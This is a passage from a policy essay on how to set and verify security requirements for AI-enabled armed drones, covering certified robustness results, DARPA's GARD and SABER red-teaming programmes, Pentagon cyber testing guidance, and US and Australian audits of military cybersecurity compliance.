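Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this objection in general terms in *Position*. Montague works for DST Group, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence. They point out that a certificate doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether someone has already tampered with the image. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be useless but would earn a certificate each time. They add that certificates can help attackers by revealing where to search, and that buyers who trust the word "guarantee" may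 neglect other protection.

A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and can certify at a given radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) developed a method that adjusts the noise to each image, and compared it with earlier methods on ImageNet.

| Radius | Best in 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | New method in 2025 | Best of all methods compared in 2025 |
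|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 17.0% | 25.2% |

Methods have improved, but slowly. No single method was best at every radius, and even at radius 1, which is much too small for the painted roof, only about half the images had a correct, certified label. The new method took nearly 23 seconds to certify each tiny CIFAR-10 image on a powerful graphics card. At that speed, certifying one second of video at 30 frames per second would take more than 11 minutes. Testers could do this in a laboratory, but the certificates would apply only to the laboratory's images, not to those the camera captures over a battlefield.

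### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks against AI. When it announced one of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), DARPA (2019) noted that existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

The products listed in DARPA's *GARD* are mainly tools for testing. They include Armory (a virtual platform for repeatable tests), a toolbox of attacks and defences, training materials, and a set of images called APRICOT for research on physical patches. DARPA (2021) said researchers could use Armory to try their defences against known attacks and then change the scenario. In March 2024 the agency handed tools from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to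 shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A regulator could use this kind of platform to give every supplier the same test, but the programme didn't produce a pass mark.

The newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), examines whether laboratory attacks work in the field. DARPA's *SABER* says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The risks may be lower than laboratory results suggest, because dust, distance and movement may defeat a pattern that worked in a laboratory, or higher, because an enemy may combine methods that researchers have only studied separately.

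SABER will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and let it combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. The programme lasts 24 months and includes one nine-month exercise with a self-driving ground vehicle and another with a drone, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). It doesn't cover language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an attacker can also target the sensors, the data links and the surroundings. A good score for the classifier alone could therefore overstate how well the drone resists attack.

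SABER's main measure is a score for the red team. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

Here R is the red team's effectiveness, not the radius above. P is the share of normal performance that the weapon keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 10 metres per second slows to 6 under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the average is 0.5 and R is 2.

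The programme aims to raise R by 40 percent between the first and last experiments of each exercise, from 2 to 2.8 in this case. If it succeeds, an unchanged vehicle will look easier to attack after nine months. The increase is good for research, but it makes R a poor pass mark unless the rule also specifies how skilled the attackers must be.

According to Bastian's presentation, as of March 2025 the department also lacked established phases for testing AI security, a testing ground for combined attacks and proper guidelines for accrediting AI red teams.

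SABER's contractors started work only in 2026. *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin won contracts worth US$3.9 million and US$4.7 million in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, US$4 million contract that includes field tests. No results were public by early December 2026. If the 24 months began in February, the drone exercise should end in late 2027.

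### The Pentagon's guidance on cyber testing

The Pentagon has more mature guidance for testing weapons against ordinary hacking. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a presentation by a Pentagon testing official, describes the June 2025 third edition of the department's guidebook on cyber testing during development. The new edition drops a fixed sequence of six phases. Teams now test, fix and retest throughout development, and repeatedly assess how an attack could affect the mission.

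The guidebook calls for measurable, testable requirements, which each programme derives from its own mission and threats. The standard illustrates this with a fictional system for managing emergency vehicles. Its eight main requirements include preventing unauthorised programs from running, reporting abnormal behaviour and maintaining the mission "despite system compromises". None contains a number, so the programme's team would have to add the thresholds.

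Testers also rate how easily an attacker could use each way into the system. In the example, USB ports that technicians had disabled and filled with epoxy score 1 out of 5, while suppliers' deliveries score 5 because testing agencies have demonstrated successful attacks through them. The ratings help a team decide where to spend its testing time, but two teams could reasonably give different scores.

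In July 2025, a manual of required testing activities was awaiting signature, and the department planned to publish an appendix on AI-enabled systems that August. The guidebook's most useful idea for AI is that a weapon should cope after part of it has failed. Testers can apply that idea to a classifier without knowing how an enemy will fool it.

### Three forms of requirement

| Form | How it might read for the example drone | What a pass shows |
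|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | The classifier mistakes at most 1 percent of civilian vehicles for targets, even when they carry hostile patterns | The testers found nothing worse with the attacks they tried |
| Test effort | Independent testers with a copy of the model attack it for six weeks, using any method, and report everything they find | Competent people looked for weaknesses |
| System response | When the classifier wrongly reports a bus as an armoured vehicle, the drone doesn't strike it | The drone can contain that mistake, whatever caused it |

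Exceeding the 1 percent limit in clause 5 of the candidate minimum is a sound reason to reject a weapon, but staying within it is weak evidence that the weapon is secure. If testers find a pattern that makes the classifier mistake 10 percent of buses for targets, the drone is clearly unsafe, and no later discovery can change that. If they find no such pattern, an enemy with more time or a newer method still might.

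A minimum level of test effort is easy to enforce, because an examiner can check who did the testing, for how long and with what computing power. It also encourages the tailored attacks that exposed so many weak defences. But requiring effort alone would let a manufacturer fund six weeks of attacks, record a serious weakness and sell the drone anyway. The attacks possible in six weeks will also change each year as AI improves, so a regulator would need to update the required tools regularly.

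Testers can test how a drone responds to classification errors by disconnecting its classifier and sending false reports in its place. If the classifier recognises six types of object, there are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to mistake one type for another, and testers can try every one at high and low confidence. They don't need to find the practically endless number of images that could cause those mistakes. They check that the drone attacks nothing without the operator's approval, stays inside the permitted area and breaks off when its thermal camera data conflicts with the false report.

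This approach works only if something other than the classifier can catch the mistake. An operator who sees a confident label on a blurry video may approve the strike. Testers could measure that risk by giving operators both true and false labels, although the result would depend on how tired and hurried the operators were. Comparing two cameras won't help either if an enemy can fool both at once.

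A weapon that selects its own targets has no operator to catch the classifier's mistakes. Its designers can limit where and for how long it operates, but this doesn't protect civilians inside the permitted area. The classifier's reliability matters most for these weapons, and nobody can yet certify it against a determined enemy. That is a reason to use them only where few civilians are likely to be, however well they score in tests.

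The evidence supports making system response the binding requirement for the classifier, alongside firm pass marks for authentication, signed software and lost-link behaviour. Independent testers should also be required to run tailored attacks and be able to reject a weapon that exceeds a numerical limit. A regulator shouldn't present that limit as the failure rate soldiers or civilians can expect in war. Opponents are right that nobody can measure a classifier's resistance to unknown attacks, but this rules out only part of a minimum standard.

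A follow-up trial could show whether the numerical limit deserves more trust. Researchers would take ten classifiers that met the 1 percent limit and ten that narrowly missed it, wait a year, and have new red teams attack them all with the latest tools in field conditions. The limit would be a useful guide to security if the classifiers that passed still mistook only 1 or 2 percent of civilian vehicles for targets and the others did clearly worse, but not if both groups failed about equally often.

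SABER may provide evidence sooner, because its red team will attack the same kind of weapon four times over nine months. If the damage levels off as the team improves, a fixed amount of testing may come close to finding the worst case. If the damage is still growing in the last experiment, any pass mark based on an earlier experiment would have been too lenient.

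## Whether security requirements are met when nobody outside can check them

A requirement that drones ignore forged commands is easy to test, but it protects people only if the drones in service meet it. Auditors in the United States and Australia have examined whether military systems meet their security requirements. In both countries, they found that many systems did not, and that some officials had believed or reported that security was satisfactory.

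### The 2018 review of American weapons

In October 2018 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, its first review of cybersecurity in weapons programmes. Auditors read reports of security tests that military teams had run between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development, and interviewed staff from nine programme offices chosen to cover every armed service.

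Nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could cause a mission to fail. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several found working passwords online because nobody had changed the defaults. One team made users' screens display a message to insert two quarters to continue.

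Operators often didn't notice the testers' intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system during a test, and its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. The testers mostly used simple tools, and one team had only 41 hours with its target, so a skilled enemy with months to work would probably have found more.

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested for security. They listed the security controls they had applied as evidence. Some officials whose systems had done badly in tests called the tests unrealistic, because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this, since an enemy doesn't have a tester's limits on time and money. In one case the testers broke in through flaws that an earlier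 test had revealed. The programme had fixed one of the 20 flaws from that test, and its officials said the rest remained because of a contractor's error.

These results seriously undermine the view that specialists can be left to choose and apply controls themselves. But GAO didn't pick the nine offices at random, and programmes could still fix flaws before their weapons entered service. We therefore can't use the review to estimate what share of weapons in use was vulnerable.

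GAO also found that cybersecurity was neglected partly because many weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirements until about 2014. Testers said that programme offices tried to avoid security assessments, arguing that they shouldn't be evaluated against requirements they didn't have. The department then began applying its cybersecurity policies to weapons, and assessments became more common. Awareness of hacking was growing at the same time, so the new policies may not be the only cause of the increase.

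### What has changed since 2018

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five weapons programmes and found that three had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Some programmes later added vague ones. The Defense Department's own guidance warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

Five programmes is a small sample, and GAO also reported progress, including more security testing during development. It recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps give their programmes guidance on writing security requirements, acceptance criteria and verification methods into contracts. The Air Force already had such guidance, and the Army published its own in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs by the end of fiscal 2028, seven and a half years after the recommendation.

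More recently, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees weapons testing for the Pentagon, judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Survivable systems can keep performing their critical functions under the threats they are likely to face. The other six fell short mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems were judged survivable.

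Twelve systems are too few to establish that the rise from 30 to 50 percent is a trend. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79 percent. The rating also covers threats other than cyberattacks, such as missiles and jamming. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations that year, DOT&E lacked the data to judge at least one aspect of performance. In some tests, parts of the network were off limits to the cyber team.

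DOT&E has also lost many of its staff. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to drop any work that the law didn't require and to cut civilian jobs. The figures in this table come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team has nearly recovered, but the office as a whole is half its former size. It oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024, partly because it merged some entries on its list. In July 2025, for example, it stopped overseeing operational testing of a ship-launched missile system, so it won't assess whether that system can survive a cyber attack. The Navy still plans to finish its own operational tests.

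The gap is widest for weapons that the Pentagon buys through its fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts planned spending on 23 of the most expensive fast-track programmes at US$49 billion or more. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although it had received US$10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. DOT&E staff told GAO (2026) they were concerned that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some tests, though this is not evidence that any service has done so.

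Cheap drones can escape this scrutiny without anyone intending it. DOT&E mainly oversees programmes that are very expensive, interest Congress or provide a critical capability. In GAO's 2018 review, a "major" programme generally meant one expected to spend more than US$480 million on development or US$2.79 billion on purchases. Australia's order for 300 small drones would fall far below both thresholds.

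Testers may also lack the means to examine AI. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that testers didn't have the right facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI and cyber warfare. A year later, DOT&E still listed software and data analysis among the skills needed to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

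### The 2024 Australian audit

A public Australian government policy that binds Defence requires a named officer to authorise each computer system before it handles official information. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported on whether Defence was following this rule. Its auditors analysed Defence's records, interviewed officials and traced five systems through the authorisation process, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and two other parts of Defence. They favoured expensive systems with recent authorisations.

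They concluded that Defence's arrangements were "partly effective", but many of the detailed findings were worse than that suggests. By June 2024 Defence had entered only 5 percent of the relevant systems in its authorisation database, and the database's own authorisation had lapsed. Of the systems entered, 47 percent had an expired authorisation or none. Only 12 percent had an authorisation listed as active, and almost a third of those had passed their expiry date, so only about 8 percent had a current one.

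It is unclear how dangerous this was. Defence hadn't recorded whether most of the unauthorised systems were still in use, so some may have been switched off years earlier. But all five systems the auditors traced had been authorised without mandatory security documents, and Defence couldn't show that assessors had checked whether the security controls worked. The colleagues who reviewed the assessments hadn't noticed the missing documents.

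In reporting to government for 2020–21, Defence gave itself the top rating, "excelled", for authorising systems before use, and wrote that it applied "a rigorous certification process to all ICT systems". But its internal auditors had found in May 2020 that 44 percent of recorded systems had expired authorisations. The defence minister had asked in September 2019 for a measure of progress in reducing unapproved systems, and Defence never supplied one.

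In 2024, internal reviewers suggested at least twice that a report to Defence's security committee should include the number of systems that hadn't been through the process. Defence left the number out, saying its statistics weren't reliable enough and might mislead the committee. That was a weak reason to withhold the figure from senior officials, since Defence could have included it with a warning.

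Defence agreed to all eight of ANAO's recommendations, which cover training, records, compliance and honest reporting, and promised to update ministers at least once a year. It had already released a new authorisation framework in May 2024, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect the controls on every system.

### Australian ships and aircraft

Most of these figures are for systems that store and process information. Defence's inventory lists systems that help with physical tasks separately, and that category would probably include a drone's flight computer. But the auditors also examined how the Navy and Air Force handle systems on ships and aircraft, and found evidence that some equipment enters service without the required security checks.

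Since August 2022 the Navy has required an internal cyberworthiness audit before it releases a ship or other capability from maintenance, and at least every two years after that. ANAO obtained seven of these audits from 2022 and 2023. All seven found problems with authorisation documents, and five identified systems that nobody had authorised. The Navy put six of the seven capabilities into operational use before authorising their systems. In three cases the internal auditors had advised against delaying or preventing the release.

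An October 2023 briefing to a senior Navy officer stated that less than 1 percent of certain Navy-owned maritime systems had an authorisation or a current cyberworthiness plan. The Navy had earlier listed priority systems whose compromise would have an "extreme" impact, but it hadn't authorised them as of June 2024. Officials had agreed in 2022 that these systems needed authorisation, but said the responsible area didn't have the skills or capacity to authorise them all.

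The Air Force seems to have improved from a very low base. According to briefings in 2018 and 2019, about 3 percent of its systems had an authorisation. By February 2024, 20 percent of the systems on its list had a full or provisional authorisation, although more than half of those authorisations had expired.

A missing authorisation means that no official had formally accepted the ship's remaining risk, which is the safeguard that Defence's approach depends on. It doesn't prove that the ship is easy to hack or untested, since engineers may have secured it well and neglected the paperwork. A military directive of December 2020 allows only authorised systems to go on operations. Defence's cyberworthiness rules are therefore firmer than the ratings that officials described to the Senate in 2018, but the Navy's practice did not yet meet those rules.

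In March 2024, Navy officials reported that they were developing a tool to assess the cyber risks of the Navy's ships and other platforms. They planned to test it on one capability, which the Navy would then consider for authorisation that November.

### Whether publishing a rule improves compliance

The Australian findings are awkward for advocates of a public minimum, because the rule that Defence broke was already public and binding. Defence assessed its own compliance, and no outside body had to approve a system before use. A published rule for armed drones could fail in the same way if the armed forces judged their own compliance.

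None of these audits compared a published requirement with a secret one, so they can't show whether publication would have led to better security. Auditors also tend to look where they expect problems. For example, senators had been questioning Defence about its authorisations since June 2021, before ANAO began its work.

In July 2018 Australia's Department of Defence replaced its detailed security manual with broad principles, reasoning that people who "know their business" are best placed to set requirements. The change looks like a natural experiment, because the new framework dropped annual reviews, compulsory training for authorising officers, and a rule that officials must close a system if it missed the conditions of a provisional authorisation.

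That change probably doesn't explain most of the later failures. The briefings that gave the Air Force's 3 percent figure also called it "unrealistic" to authorise every system by September 2018, only two months after the new framework began. Most of the backlog must therefore have built up under the old manual, whose detailed rules hadn't secured compliance either.

Civilian industry offers better evidence that public rules can change behaviour when somebody enforces them. Porsche, for example, withdrew the petrol Macan under the EU's car rules. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has no legal power but normally publishes what it finds after 90 days. When the team started in 2014, some fixes took more than six months. It reported that by 2019 companies were fixing 97.7 percent of the flaws within the deadline.

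Other things changed in the software industry over those five years, so the deadline may not explain the whole improvement. A government also couldn't simply apply the same rule to weapons, because publishing an unfixed flaw in an armed drone could get people killed. But it could still make missing the deadline have an automatic consequence, for example by requiring that any serious flaw still unfixed after 90 days be reported secretly to a parliamentary committee.

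Public reports have less effect when ignoring them has no consequence. In every annual report since fiscal 2021, DOT&E has urged the Navy to pay for the more demanding simulated threats it needs to test the electronic warfare system that protects its ships from missiles. The Navy was still working on the funding in the fifth report. Public reports still give legislators something to act on. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) used GAO's findings on DOT&E's staff cuts in a letter that August, although the letter gives the original number of posts as 126 and GAO's table adds up to 89.

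### Checking weapons without revealing their flaws

Government auditors have ways to report on security without helping an enemy. GAO didn't name the weapons it examined in 2018, let the department review the text for secrets, and arranged a classified briefing for Congress. ANAO took advice from the Australian Signals Directorate about the risks of publishing technical details. It didn't name the five systems and gave most results as percentages. DOT&E publishes summaries of its tests and puts sensitive findings in classified reports.

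An international scheme called the Common Criteria does something similar for individual products, such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests the product against stated requirements, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Anyone can read the certificate and a summary, but the detailed test report stays confidential. Australia and the United States both take part, and members recognise many of each other's certificates. The scheme's main weakness is that laboratories have a reason to be lenient, because manufacturers usually choose and pay them.

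A government could adapt this model to armed drones. The independent examiner would need full access to a drone's design and the power to refuse the drone. This table lists who else might see the results.

| Information | Legislators with clearances | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements and test methods | Yes | Yes |
| Designs that passed | Yes, with full reports | Names and dates |
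| Designs that failed, and why | Immediately | No |
| Emergency waivers | Each one, with reasons | A total for the past three years |
| Examiner's staff and number of tests | Yes | Every year |

Readers could work out which designs failed by seeing which are missing from the list of those that passed. This does no harm if the rule keeps every failed drone out of service. But if a commander sends one to the front under a waiver, an enemy who captures it and finds it isn't on the list will know it is worth attacking. The examiner could publish the list a year late, or leave out some designs that passed, so that a missing name reveals little. Totals can also expose weaknesses. If an army has only two types of drone and reports one waiver, an enemy has an even chance of guessing which type is weak.

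Outside checks don't need to be frequent to change a supplier's behaviour. A supplier that leaves a A$100 key chip out of 300 drones saves A$30,000. Suppose that getting caught would cost it the order, and A$300,000 in profit. Cheating then pays only if the chance of getting caught is less than

30,000 ÷ 300,000 = 10 percent

An examiner who compares the keys of two drones from a delivery will almost certainly notice that they are identical, so checking one delivery in five would be enough to deter this supplier. If nobody outside checks, the supplier's main risk is that an enemy finds the shared key, perhaps years after the buyer has paid.

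This kind of deterrence works less well on a programme office than on a company. An office that fields an insecure weapon loses no profit, and its officials may win praise for delivering on time. The examiner's power to keep the weapon out of service therefore matters more than any penalty.

That power also needs protection from political pressure. The defense secretary cut DOT&E from 89 posts to 30 within about a month, even though the office exists by law and reports to Congress. A law could guarantee an examiner's budget and let only the legislature reduce it. If the examiner also had to publish its staff numbers and the number of designs it had tested, outsiders could see when checks were declining without learning anything about a particular weapon.
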